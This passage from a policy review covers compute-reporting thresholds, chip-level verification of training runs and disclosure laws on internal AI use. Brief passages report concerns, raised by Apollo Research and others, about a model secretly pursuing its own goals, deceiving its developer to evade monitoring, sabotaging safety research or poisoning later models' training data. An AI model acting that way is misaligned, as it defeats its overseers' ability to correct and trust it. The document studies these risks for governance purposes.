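Many developers rent chips from cloud companies, which are a second source for the same number. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) propose that these companies verify the identity of large customers and record their compute use, much as banks keep customer records to prevent money laundering. The cloud companies could then check whether a customer had reported a large run, and might refuse service to customers that broke the rules.

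Cloud companies already have billing records and basic technical data on how their hardware is used. Heim and colleagues conclude that the companies could probably develop ways to use this information to distinguish a large training run from other work and measure its size, without reading customers' code.

Executive Order 14110 started on a narrower version, for foreign customers only. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a "know your customer" (KYC) rule, summarised in AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024). It would have required US cloud companies to identify their foreign customers and to report any transaction they knew could result in the training of a large model with potential for malicious hacking. The law firm Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements* points out that "knew" included deliberately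 avoiding finding out. *BIS Proposes Rule to Address Challenges of Artificial Intelligence*, from the law firm Morrison Foerster, notes that the department had yet to decide which models counted.

The rule was not final in March 2025, and it doesn't appear to have taken effect since. Trump rescinded the Biden order behind the requirement to report training runs, but the legal basis for the duty to identify customers survived, because it came from an order Trump had signed in January 2021.

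Heim and colleagues wanted to extend such checks to American customers, who include most of the companies at the frontier. But some of these companies own their data centres or have close ties to the firm that does, so Google, for example, would be reporting on itself. Heim and colleagues rightly say that a developer should not escape the rules by treating its computing as internal, but an internal record lacks the main attraction of the scheme, a second company with its own accounts. They also warn that developers could move their work to countries with looser rules unless several governments adopt the scheme.

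### What a compute report does not show

A truthful report shows that a large training run is planned or has taken place, who is responsible and roughly how big it is, but not whether the developer worked safely. Two companies would report the same 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP even if one tested its new model for a month before its staff used it and the other skipped the tests. The EU doesn't count the compute spent on testing.

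Cloud records have the same limit. Heim and colleagues say that a provider currently can't tell whether a customer ran a particular evaluation without direct access to the customer's code and data. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency behind the 2024 reporting proposal, was therefore optimistic when it called the information vital for ensuring that AI met stringent standards of safety and reliability. Officials could use a quarterly notice to decide which companies to question, but the notice wouldn't replace that questioning.

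Such notices are still useful because one that arrives before training begins gives officials months of warning that there will be a new model to ask about. The notice has to be true, and engineers have since worked on ways to check that.

### Objections to thresholds

Researchers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less compute. If the compute needed for a given level of ability halves every year, matching a model that took 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2023 would take 5 × 10²⁴ in 2026, half the EU threshold of 10²⁵. More companies can also afford runs above the threshold, including some whose models are far from the best. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models were likely to pass the threshold in the coming months, and that the Commission had not committed to updating it.

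A fixed threshold can thus be too low for some models and too high for others. According to Bertuzzi's *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (2025), France and Germany had pushed for a higher threshold to reduce the burden on local firms. Raising it would remove some ordinary models from the list but also let through more of the efficient ones. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reports that a review of the threshold was among the Commission's priorities for the year. Small specialised models are a related problem, which the US tried to address with a lower threshold for biological data.

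Reinforcement learning adds computation that the usual formula leaves out when applied to the original training text. In this kind of training, a model attempts many tasks, and the developer adjusts the weights to favour the attempts that succeed. Generating a token takes about 2 operations per parameter, so if the 400-billion-parameter model produces 10 trillion tokens of attempts, generating them alone takes 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The Commission's rule should include most of this computation, because the attempts contribute to the model's abilities. A developer that used 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP on pretraining and another 2 × 10²⁴ on reinforcement learning would cross the threshold partway through the second stage, and would have to notify the Commission then.

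A threshold based on training compute doesn't count inference, the computing used to run a finished model. A model may solve more difficult problems if it runs for longer on each one, and a company can run thousands of copies at once on its own research. Neither adds to the compute used to train that model.

Developers can also spread one training run over several sites. Three data centres with capacities of 4 × 10¹⁹ operations per second would each have been below the limit in the US cluster rule, though their combined capacity exceeded it. The rule on models would still have applied, because it counted the total computation wherever the chips were. But cloud records would be less useful if a customer divided the work equally among three providers, because each would see only a third of it.

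Splitting a training run into successive stages is a less effective way to stay under the computing threshold in EU law. A developer might train a model with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, save it, and continue with the same amount again under a new name. The Commission treats all stages after the start of the large training run as one model and counts the earlier training of any weights the developer reuses, so it would count 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP in total. Distillation, which passes on a model's abilities without copying its weights, remains the easier way to avoid the threshold.

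Defenders reply that thresholds are only a first filter. The Commission calls training compute an "imperfect proxy" for what a model can do, and a company can present evidence that its model doesn't belong among the most advanced. Sastry and colleagues recommend leaving small-scale computing alone and reviewing the controls periodically. This is a good answer for models that cross the threshold without being dangerous, because the company files a notice and argues its case, and thousands of smaller developers never have to file anything.

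The EU's rules deal less well with dangerous models that fall below the computing threshold. The Commission can classify such a model as a systemic risk on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel, but first someone has to find out that the model exists and what it can do.

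## 2023 to 2026: designs for verifying what chips were used for

A developer that notifies the European Commission of a large training run calculates the run's size itself. Outsiders need evidence from the chips to check that figure or any other claim about the run. Yonadav Shavit of Harvard University published an early design for collecting that evidence in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Chinchilla is a language model that DeepMind trained in 2022 with about 6 × 10²³ FLOP.

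Shavit imagines a government checking whether a company or another government is following a rule on training, and assumes the party being checked would break the rule if it could still appear to comply. The rule might limit total compute, forbid certain training data, or require approval for a model that scores too high on a test of dangerous abilities.

### Fingerprints, records and inspections

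A large model does not fit on one chip, so developers divide its weights among many. Each chip holds a slice that changes with every training step. In Shavit's design, the chip's built-in software pauses the chip at random moments, on average once every ten days in the worked examples, and copies the slice to the developer's own storage. It also uses a standard formula to compute a short string, called a hash, from the slice. The hash reveals nothing about the model, because working backwards from it to the weights is practically impossible. Changing one bit of the slice would produce a completely different hash, so the developer can't later pass off different weights as the ones the chip held.

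Inspectors can learn little from a fingerprint alone, so the developer also keeps a record of each run. The record contains the settings, the training data in order, and full copies of the model saved during training. When inspectors find a fingerprint, the developer must produce the matching record. Inspectors then repeat a few segments of the run, starting each from one saved copy and checking that the result is close to the next. They can't expect an exact match, because the hardware introduces small random differences. They don't repeat the whole run because that would take as much compute as the original training. If the record passes, inspectors can use it to determine how much compute the run used, what data went in, and what the finished model can do.

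Few developers would hand over their data and weights for these checks, so Shavit proposes running them on a small group of chips that both sides trust and that have no connection to the outside world. The developer first gives the inspectors only hashes of the record, then loads the real files onto the trusted chips. The inspectors learn whether the record passed without seeing what is in it.

Inspectors also need to examine some of the chips in person. They choose chips at random from a list, then visit the data centre or have the chips sent to a neutral site. They confirm the serial numbers, read the stored fingerprints and look for tampering. Someone with unlimited access to a chip can usually defeat its software protections, but Shavit expects most such attacks to leave visible damage.

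The list comes from tracking chips from the factory to their owners. In 2023 fewer than two dozen factories could make the necessary class of chip, so governments could count the chips as they came off the production line. A shared directory would then record each sale, resale and breakage.

### How many chips inspectors need to check

One incriminating fingerprint is enough to expose a run, so inspectors can check a sample. If a forbidden run uses a share q of the chips, and inspectors check n chips at random, their chance of finding at least one is

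1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

Suppose the run uses 1% of the chips. Each check then misses with probability 0.99, and 300 checks all miss with probability 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so the inspectors have about a 95% chance of finding the run. If the run uses only 0.1% of the chips, they need about 3,000 checks for the same chance. In general, the number of checks needed is about 3 divided by the run's share of the chips. The total number of chips barely matters, so 300 checks work about as well on a million chips as on 50,000, provided the run uses 1% of either.

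In a month-long run with one fingerprint every ten days on average, about 5% of the chips would record none by chance, which raises the number of checks needed from 300 to about 315. A fingerprint recorded before the run crossed the limit also does not prove a violation, because the developer could have stopped training at that point. Shavit therefore calculates the odds for runs at least twice as large as the limit.

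Shavit calculates how many chips inspectors would have to check for a 90% chance of detection within 30 days. For a developer with 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, they would have to check about 770 chips a year if the limit were about 10²⁵ FLOP, the EU threshold, and about 24,300 if it were 3 × 10²³ FLOP, the size of GPT-3's training run. Shavit estimates that monitoring the whole world for runs of 10²⁵ FLOP would take 232,000 checks a year, assuming 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. That would require 232 inspectors if each could do 1,000 checks a year. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites for the United Nations, had 280 inspectors in 2021.

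These odds of detection would make violations much easier to deter. If breaking a rule saves a developer $20 million and the chance of detection is 95%, a penalty of just over $21 million is enough to make the violation unprofitable.

### A complete list and honest logs

This calculation holds only if the list of chips is complete. Suppose a forbidden run needs 1,000 of a developer's 100,000 chips, but 900 of the 1,000 are missing from the list. Inspectors who check 300 chips now have a 26% chance of finding the run, and the penalty has to exceed about $77 million. If all 1,000 are missing, even checking every chip on the list won't find the run.

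Recent smuggling suggests that a complete list would be hard to get. FDD Action (2026), a group that campaigns for tighter chip controls, cites a Financial Times report that smugglers took more than $1 billion of restricted Nvidia chips into China in three months of 2025. At an assumed $30,000 each, that is about 33,000 chips, enough for a single owner to reach 10²⁵ FLOP in about nine days at 40% utilisation. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports an allegation that the Chinese company Huawei used front companies to obtain more than two million chips from TSMC, the largest maker of advanced chips. If that is true, counting chips at the factory would not have been enough, because TSMC was mistaken about who the customer was.

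The design also depends on accurate logs. Chipmakers would write the logging software, and a rival government might suspect them of leaving a way to turn it off. Many chips already in use lack the security features that the design requires. Others are used for work unrelated to AI, such as climate modelling, and Shavit knew of no simple way to distinguish that work from AI on the chip itself, so some chips would have to be exempt. The guarantee would then cover only the chips that a developer allows inspectors to monitor.

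### Telling a true record from a false one

Inspectors must also be able to recognise a false record, a problem Shavit left open. Later in 2023, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud tested ways for an auditor to check which data a developer had used (*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*).

Their main test relies on the fact that a model briefly does better on text it has just seen. They measure this as

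memorisation of an example = average loss on unseen text − loss on the example

Loss measures how badly the model predicts a text. If the record lists certain examples between the fourth and fifth saved copies of the model, their memorisation score should jump at the fifth copy. An auditor can check this with 1% of the examples. This test and a check on the order of the data together take about 1.3% of the compute of the original training run.

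The check on order prevents a developer from inventing a dataset afterwards to fit the saved copies. The developer has to shuffle the data into an order derived from a hash of the dataset, so changing any of the data changes the whole order. If a stretch of training still looks suspicious, the auditor can repeat it, which takes extra computing power.

Choi and colleagues trained GPT-2, a small language model with 124 million parameters, on about 8.8 billion tokens. They then made false records and tried to detect them.

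| What was false in the record | Result |
|---|---|
| It joined two separate training runs | Detected: the weights jumped, and the model had no memory of the earlier data |
| The developer had made up some of the saved copies | Detected: the expected memorisation was missing |
| It listed more data than the developer had used | Flagged, even when only 5% of the data in a stretch was missing; repeating the training would confirm it |
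| It left out a substantial amount of extra data | Missed by the memorisation test; detected from unusual changes in the weights and by repeating the training |
| It left out a small amount of extra data | Not reliably detected |

These results are good for a first attempt, but they come from a very small model. By the usual formula, the GPT-2 run took about 6.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, less than a millionth of the EU threshold. The memorisation effect became clearer in larger models, up to a billion parameters, though it seemed weaker near the end of training. Choi and colleagues call their tests an opening proposal and offer no proof that they would catch someone determined to cheat.

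The method also doesn't work for reinforcement learning, because the model produces its own data during training, so the developer can't fix the order in advance. This gap has grown more serious as developers have relied more on post-training. The auditor in these experiments also saw all the data, weights and code, so a real developer would still need something like Shavit's trusted chips.

### Four plans for checking international agreements

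Four later reports consider how governments could check each other's compliance with AI agreements. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) collects ten methods and gives precedents for each. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that thinks powerful AI built under current conditions would most likely kill everyone. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, describes six "layers" of checks. The longest report, *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues), is from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative and covers which kinds of agreement states could verify at all.

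| Report | Rules to verify | Main mechanisms | Usable now | Needs more work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wasil and colleagues | No unauthorised training runs or data centres | Satellites; energy, customs and financial data; whistleblowers; inspections; location tracking and reporting by chips | Methods that states already use for other treaties | Reporting by chips, and an answer for chips already sold |
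| Scher and Thiergart | Where chips are; no large training runs; genuine test results | Inspections and cameras; repeating part of the work; limits on connections between chips; secure monitoring devices | Inspections and a register of chips | Secure location checks built into chips, at least two years; most other methods, years of research |
| Baker and colleagues | Tests, precautions, halts and disclosures for models that need thousands of chips for months | Security features in chips; devices that read network traffic; power sensors; whistleblowers; interviews; intelligence | Whistleblower programmes and interviews, with uncertain effectiveness | All three kinds of hardware |
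| Harack and colleagues | Five families of agreement, from sharing knowledge to regulating AI | Chip security features or network devices; a neutral data centre; inspections; intelligence | Agreements to pool resources, and some to share them | Rules on computing in data centres, within about five years of serious effort |

Baker and colleagues give the clearest breakdown of what inspectors have to establish: that the developer's reported work happened as described, that the models involved meet the rules, that the reported work accounts for all the computing in known data centres, and that no large data centres are hidden. Anyone trying to cheat will choose whichever of these checks is easiest to get around. If inspectors have a 95% chance of detecting three kinds of violation and a 20% chance of detecting the fourth, they have only about a 20% chance of catching a cheat.

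Several of the reports favour devices outside the chip. A device on the network could record hashes of all the data that passes between chips, and a neutral data centre could later compare them with the developer's account. Harack and colleagues think governments could design, build and install such devices in as little as several months of focused work, because the devices can use older, simpler electronics that both sides can inspect. New features inside the chips would take years. Scher and Thiergart expect a related device, a secure processor in a tamper-proof case with the AI chip, to take one to two years to develop and another year to manufacture and fit. Neither estimate is based on experience with a finished system, and Harack and colleagues concede that the cost and time of a large installation are unknown.

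The reports agree that better verification is possible if governments want it enough, but they are not four independent opinions. Scher also co-wrote the Oxford report, and Miles Brundage co-wrote both the Oxford and the RAND reports. It is also not clear that the technology arrived on schedule. Scher and Thiergart's "at least two years" ended in November 2026. In March 2026, MIRI's *Summary* of their report still listed better protection against tampering as something to develop.

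More capable AI could also weaken these systems after governments install them. Scher and Thiergart point out that attacks that now require a large team at a top intelligence agency might become common once AI systems can do expert work. Software can be improved in response, but replacing chips takes years.

Monitoring can also do harm. Inspectors might leak a company's secrets, and whoever controls equipment that can block forbidden computing has power over someone else's data centre. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any use of that power.

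The designs in all four reports are meant to work even against a hostile government with billions to spend. A government checking its own companies has an easier job. MIRI notes that companies are generally less willing to break laws, so some of the methods would be excessive for domestic regulation. Ordinary logs, occasional inspections and heavy penalties for lying might be enough for a regulator.

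### The comparison with nuclear inspections

Shavit's design for verifying chip use borrows openly from nuclear inspection, which faces a similar problem. The same centrifuges can enrich uranium for a power station or a bomb, so inspectors need to know how a plant uses them.

In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) looks for an AI equivalent to each of 24 tools that the IAEA uses. She judges how technically difficult each equivalent would be, whether it needs several countries to cooperate, who would want it and how soon it could start. She works through three examples in detail.

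The IAEA keeps a database of news, scientific papers and other open sources. It updates the database twice a day, and analysts correct it by hand. Krawec rates a similar database for AI as highly feasible, because researchers could build one without anyone's permission. She rates the feasibility of voluntary reporting, in which states tell the IAEA more than they have to, as medium. AI developers already do something similar when they publish system cards, but they can stop at any time.

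Krawec's third example is the inventory a nuclear site must submit, listing the quantity and location of all its material. An AI equivalent would list the chips and other equipment in each data centre. She rates it low because no international body has the power to demand it. Yet Shavit's sampling depends most on this tool. An open-source database, the easiest of the three to create, can only collect what companies and journalists have already made public.

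The comparison also fails once a model exists. Nuclear inspectors can compare a site's inventory with the material they measure there, and missing material is a warning. Someone can copy a model's weights without anything going missing, and Shavit says later copies could run undetected on ordinary consumer hardware. Counting chips may help catch a forbidden training run, but it won't show how many copies of the finished model exist.

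Inspections may also be politically difficult. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) notes that Soviet objections to on-site inspections held up arms control during the Cold War. The agreements the two sides reached in the early 1970s relied on satellites and other remote monitoring. The paper suggests starting with trial inspections of only the largest data centres, perhaps limited to checking random chips or racks for tampering. Wasil and colleagues cite a later and more encouraging precedent, the US–Russian treaty New START, which allowed 18 inspections a year. If a developer's chips were in few enough places, inspectors could make Shavit's 770 checks in 18 visits by examining about 43 chips each time.

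### Prototypes and laws on chip location

Practical work seems to have gone furthest on locating chips, which is the simplest problem. One method sends the chip a message from a server in a known place and times the reply. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds can be at most 1,000 kilometres away. Using several servers can narrow the location further. *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026) reports that developers of the method have already demonstrated it on Nvidia H100s. Such a demonstration shows that the timing works, but not that the secret key used to prove the chip's identity would be safe from a determined state.

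In the United States, members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. It would make companies such as Nvidia include location checks in chips before exporting them, according to Reuters's *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). A version that the House Rules Committee (2025) published in August 2025 gives the government a year after enactment to impose the requirement. An earlier text, the committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), would have accepted periodic on-site audits or certificates from a US company instead of timed messages. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act*, which supports the bill, adds that companies would have to tell the Commerce Department if a chip turned up in the wrong place.

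The bill was not yet law in July 2026. In *Tech* (2026), Senator Banks's office shared a news report that the Senate planned to include it in the annual defence bill, which itself might not pass. NTD's *Senate Passes Legislation to Create Whistleblower Program to Stop Smuggling* (2026) reported that the Senate had unanimously passed a separate bill in May, the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which would set up a whistleblower programme for chip smuggling. That bill still needed the House's approval.

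The Chip Security Act would help governments build part of the list that Shavit's design needs. But its location requirement covers only chips that leave the United States or change hands abroad, so it would miss those in the American data centres of OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. The Act also does not require chips to record what they are used for, so a government could confirm that a chip is where its export licence says without knowing what it is training.

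### Can chip records show that work was safe?

Designs for verifying what chips were used for can partly check whether developers follow a safe practice, if someone can state that practice as a rule about models, data and code. Baker and colleagues' examples include testing a model at regular intervals during training and halting work on a model that poses unmanageable risks.

Chip logs could help an inspector check the rule that a developer must test a new model before its staff use it widely, because the tests and the staff's requests both run on chips and involve the same weights. If the logs showed that a test program ran on a model with a certain fingerprint on 3 March, and that a model with the same fingerprint began answering staff on 5 March, the inspector could confirm the order without relying on the developer's own dates. Scher and Thiergart describe a similar check to ensure that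 a developer doesn't submit one model for testing and use another. The test would run in a sealed part of the chip that accepts only code both sides have approved, which would also keep the weights and the test questions secret.

Showing that staff did not use the model before 3 March is harder, because inspectors have to account for everything the company's chips did in the preceding weeks. Harack and colleagues list proving such negative claims among the main challenges of AI verification. Baker and colleagues designed their methods for activities that occupy thousands of chips for months, but fifty engineers trying out a model might need only a few chips.

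Even a perfect log would not show whether the test was good. MIRI says that in 2026 AI models' abilities are still growing faster than evaluators' ability to test them. The log also would not show whether a manager had read a worrying result and approved the model anyway.

Scher and Thiergart consider a more ambitious rule that would require developers to have an approved safety case for all frontier development. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe, for example because the model is too weak to cause one or because the controls around it would prevent one. The developer would submit its plans for training, testing and control to an international body before starting.

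Inspectors could then repeat parts of the training to check that it followed the plan, and repeat some of the experiments the developer had offered as evidence. If the safety case relied on software that monitors the model's answers, they could require the weights to stay in a few secure data centres and check that the software was running there. Scher and Thiergart say most of this technology is immature, so if governments wanted such a rule soon, inspectors would probably have to read the developer's code themselves. Scher and Thiergart also point out that a safety case can be bad even if the developer follows it perfectly.

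Wasil and colleagues also propose using human inspectors, who would visit AI developers, review code, check that the company had carried out the tests and safeguards it promised, and interview key staff about safety. The paper leaves the details of verifying tests to future research. These visits resemble the company audits that others have since developed, and auditors could compare the answers they receive with chip records.

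### Research that needs little computing

Limits on research itself are harder to verify. Suppose several countries agreed to ban work on a new training method because it would make AI progress dangerously fast. Shavit notes that training a harmful model takes the same hardware as training a useful one, and that the two differ at most in code and data. Inspectors would have to find the method in the records of individual training runs, and researchers can often test a method on a small model first.

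Small runs are hard to detect. One H100 at 40% utilisation could finish the GPT-2 run by Choi and colleagues in under five hours. If the chip recorded a fingerprint every ten days on average, the chance of recording one during the run would be only about 2%. Larger experiments are not much easier to find. By Shavit's formula, a 90% chance of detecting a run of 10²³ FLOP in a stock of 100,000 chips would require about 76,000 checks a year, a hundred times as many as for a run of 10²⁵ FLOP.

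More frequent fingerprints would help, but they would interrupt legitimate work more. The smallest experiments can run on gaming hardware, and Shavit considers it unacceptable to monitor people's personal computers. Baker and colleagues also leave small-scale computing out of their plan, and say this omission could be seen as an advantage because it limits government overreach.

A limit on the total amount of research computing looks much more practical. Shavit designed the system to catch large runs, but it requires a developer to produce a record for every fingerprint that inspectors find, because otherwise nobody could tell whether it came from a small run or a large one. Inspectors could estimate how a company divides its computing from a random sample of fingerprints. If 180 out of 300 came from experiments, the true share would probably be between 54% and 66%. A company that ran 500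 small experiments would then struggle to pass them off as work for customers. The two sides would still have to agree on what counts as an experiment, which may be harder than making the estimate.

This would show inspectors how much research a company does, but they would still have to find out whether any of it used the banned method. Scher and Thiergart say that if frontier development stopped needing much computing, governments would have to fall back on whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence, and they are unsure how well these would work. Tracking the relevant researchers might be more effective, but Scher and Thiergart warn that it raises problems of privacy and national sovereignty.

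Whistleblowers are also less likely in a small project. Baker and colleagues doubt that methods that rely on people would reliably catch small-scale uses of AI, because so few people need to know about them. Research automation could further reduce the number who need to know by letting a few people do work that once took a large team.

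## 2025 and early 2026: disclosure laws reach research inside companies

Research automation starts inside companies, when staff use existing models to develop the next ones. In early 2025, most AI rules still applied only once a model was released. Two reports that year argued that such rules would miss the most important models.

### The argument that rules begin too late

Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, argued in *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) that a law applying only at release could miss the strongest models. A company has a new model before anyone else does, so the most capable model in the world is probably one that only its developer can use. Its most valuable use may be AI research, because good AI researchers are the scarcest staff these companies have. If the model speeds up research, the company gets a better model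 sooner and its lead grows. The company may then release less, to keep the advantage to itself.

Stix and colleagues focus on two dangers. The first is that a model that secretly pursues its own goals could influence the design of its successors while helping with research. The second is that a few people in one company could gain enormous economic and political power before anyone outside noticed.

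The step about release is the weakest part of this argument. Anthropic's decision to give Claude Mythos Preview only to selected partners loosely supports it, but AI companies also make money by selling access to good models. The rest of the argument requires only a delay between internal use and release, and such delays do happen. Stix and colleagues admit that outsiders know very little about how companies use their models internally, which makes the size of the danger hard to judge.

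Ashwin Acharya and Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, raised similar concerns in their 2025 report on managing risks from internal AI systems. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) cites their report on the danger that a misaligned or hacked model could manipulate safety research, put security holes in a company's code or poison later models' training data. Acharya and Delaney also proposed regular reports on internal models and outside evaluations of them.

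Stix and colleagues reviewed more than 20 American and European legal texts, some in force and some only proposed, and found that most used "deploy" in a way that could include internal use. They also found that rules for dangerous pathogens, new chemicals and new pesticides already restrict work done before there is a product. Their recommendations for AI, which companies could ignore, were to test models for hidden goals before using them internally, and to share a system card with selected staff and government agencies at that point instead of at release.

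### California's SB 53

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the act covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting those used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A company becomes a "frontier developer" when it starts training such a model, so some duties can begin long before release. Most of the duties that concern research apply only to large developers, which have more than $500 million in yearly revenue.

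A large developer must publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must cover catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident of certain kinds, such as an AI-run cyberattack, could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The framework must also describe how the company secures the weights of unreleased models.

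One clause comes close to requiring developers to test a model before their staff use it widely. The framework must describe how the company reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when deciding to release a model "or use it extensively internally". But the company chooses what the review involves. It could promise two weeks of tests, or only that a manager will read whatever results exist at the time. As Kwon and Casper point out, the law also doesn't define "extensively", so it's unclear whether use by fifty engineers would count.

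The state can penalise a company for breaking its own framework, so whatever the company writes in it becomes binding. A company that commits to exact tests and dates therefore takes on more legal risk than one that writes something vague. Companies can weaken a commitment later, but they must publish any material change and a justification within 30 days.

Under the second duty, a large developer must every three months send California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use. The developer may choose another reasonable schedule if it tells the office in writing. Because the duty covers "any assessment", a developer that made none in a quarter would seem to have nothing to summarise, unless it had committed to one in its own framework.

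Developers must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days of discovering them, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Three of the four kinds of incident require actual harm, such as an injury after someone steals the weights. The fourth covers a model that deceives its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. This kind is more relevant to research because it could involve a model used only inside the company. The law also protects some employees who report dangers.

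The public gets much less information about internal use. SB 53 requires a developer to publish a transparency report on a frontier model only by the time a third party gets access, and access to evaluate or develop the model doesn't count. Anthropic's staff started using an early version of Claude Mythos Preview 42 days before the company published the model's system card. SB 53 allows a gap of that length or much longer.

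Suppose a developer trains a model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations and keeps it for its own researchers. It then sells a cheaper model, trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations on the private model's answers. Neither model would need a transparency report, because the cheaper one is below the threshold and no third party uses the private one. The company would still have to cover the private model in its framework and send the state a summary of any assessment, but the public might never learn that the model exists.

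An earlier draft would have required developers to disclose more publicly. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, amendments moved assessments of internal models from public disclosures to confidential summaries. They also limited some kinds of reportable incidents to those that cause actual harm, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The $1 million limit applies to each violation, and the state's Attorney General enforces it, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*. One such fine would not deter a developer that saves $20 million by skipping safety work, even if the developer were certain to be caught.

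### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act shares SB 53's thresholds and much of its wording. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to the legal alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

The differences in the New York State Senate's text mostly favour the state. A developer must report on internal use every three months unless the state agrees to another schedule. It must report an incident within 72 hours of establishing that one happened, or of learning enough to reasonably believe that one did. The penalty rises to $3 million for each violation after the first.

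New York will also require large developers to register with a new office in the Department of Financial Services, renew their registration every two years and pay the office's costs. The office must publish a list of registered developers. California's SB 53 creates no such register, so the state has to work out for itself which companies the law covers. New York's register will identify developers but not their unreleased models.

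The new office can write further rules, including extra reporting requirements. It might define how much internal use counts as "extensive", which the RAISE Act leaves as vague as SB 53 does. It can also share the quarterly summaries with other government bodies, while SB 53's clause on sharing reports mentions incidents and employees' complaints but not those summaries. Kwon and Casper note that New York has no equivalent of California's protections for employees.

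### Europe's exemptions for research

It is harder to say whether a European company has to notify the Commission about a powerful model that it keeps for itself. The AI Act has different rules for models and for AI systems (a model together with the interface and tools that make it usable), and it has several exemptions for research.

Article 2(6) exempts systems and models that a company develops and puts into service only for scientific research and development. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a company puts a system or model on the market or into service. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also leaves out models that a company uses for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market.

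A developer could use these exemptions to argue that a model helping its researchers is still in development. Kwon and Casper think this argument should usually fail. Under Article 3(11), a company can put a system into service "for own use", so the exemption for earlier development would end once staff rely on the system for real work. They read the scientific exemption as covering work such as studying models that researchers deliberately make misbehave, but not using AI to speed up the next commercial model.

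That argument works for systems, but the duties on the most powerful AI apply to models, and they begin when a company places a model on the market. Kwon and Casper answer this with Recital 97, part of the Act's introduction, which treats a model as being on the market if the company that made it builds it into a system and puts that system into service. A model that helps with research normally needs tools and access to the company's computers, so most serious internal use would meet this condition.

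The recital also contains an exception for a company's "purely internal processes" that are not essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights, but it adds that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties. On balance, the text supports applying the law to a frontier model in serious internal use. But recitals only help to interpret a law, and Kwon and Casper call the key boundaries untested. They also rely heavily on an analysis by Matteo Pistillo, who co-wrote the Apollo report, so the two works don't support this reading independently.

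Under this reading, the company that trains a private model with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP and sells a cheaper one would have to submit a notification about the private model once staff started using it for their work, if not earlier. The company's lawyers would probably argue that the model is a prototype.

### How the Code of Practice treats unfinished models

The EU published its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice on 10 July 2025. The code is voluntary and sets out how developers can meet their duties under the AI Act. Its safety chapter requires signatories to assess and reduce risks along the "entire model lifecycle", which includes development before release. They must evaluate a model again after certain changes in its training compute, the compute it uses to answer, or its tools and permissions. This requirement could apply to an important step in research, such as giving a model permission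 to launch training runs.

However, the developer decides whether a change is big enough to matter. Kwon and Casper describe a system that a company assesses in January and then changes every day in February, by training it a little more or adding a tool. By March the system may be much more capable, but the company can say that no single change was material. Their example is about American law, which also lets companies choose their own criteria for reporting changes, and they see the same weakness in the Code. A company can also make several variants of an internal model, each changing differently.

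The Commission receives less detail than these duties suggest. Signatories give it a safety framework that describes their process in general terms, but they must give it a detailed report on a particular model only when they place that model on the market. Kwon and Casper conclude that officials may see a company's policy and hear about serious incidents but learn little about its internal models. This fits poorly with their reading of Recital 97, and they don't resolve the conflict. If internal use can count as placing a model on the market, the detailed report should be due then too.

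When a detailed report is due, it must describe how the developer has used the model, including to develop, oversee or evaluate other models, so it should reveal some research automation after the fact. Signatories must also make someone responsible for assuring the board that the company manages these risks properly. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, December 2025) still found that outside checks largely missed the risks of using a model before release.

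The table compares the three regimes.

| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | EU: AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | More than 10²⁶ operations; most duties only for developers with over $500 million in revenue | Same | More than 10²⁵ FLOP, above which the Act presumes systemic risk |
| Disclosure about internal use | Public framework; confidential summary every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer chooses | Public framework; confidential summary every three months, or on another schedule the state accepts | Framework for the Commission; detailed report when the model is on the market, which may or may not include internal use |
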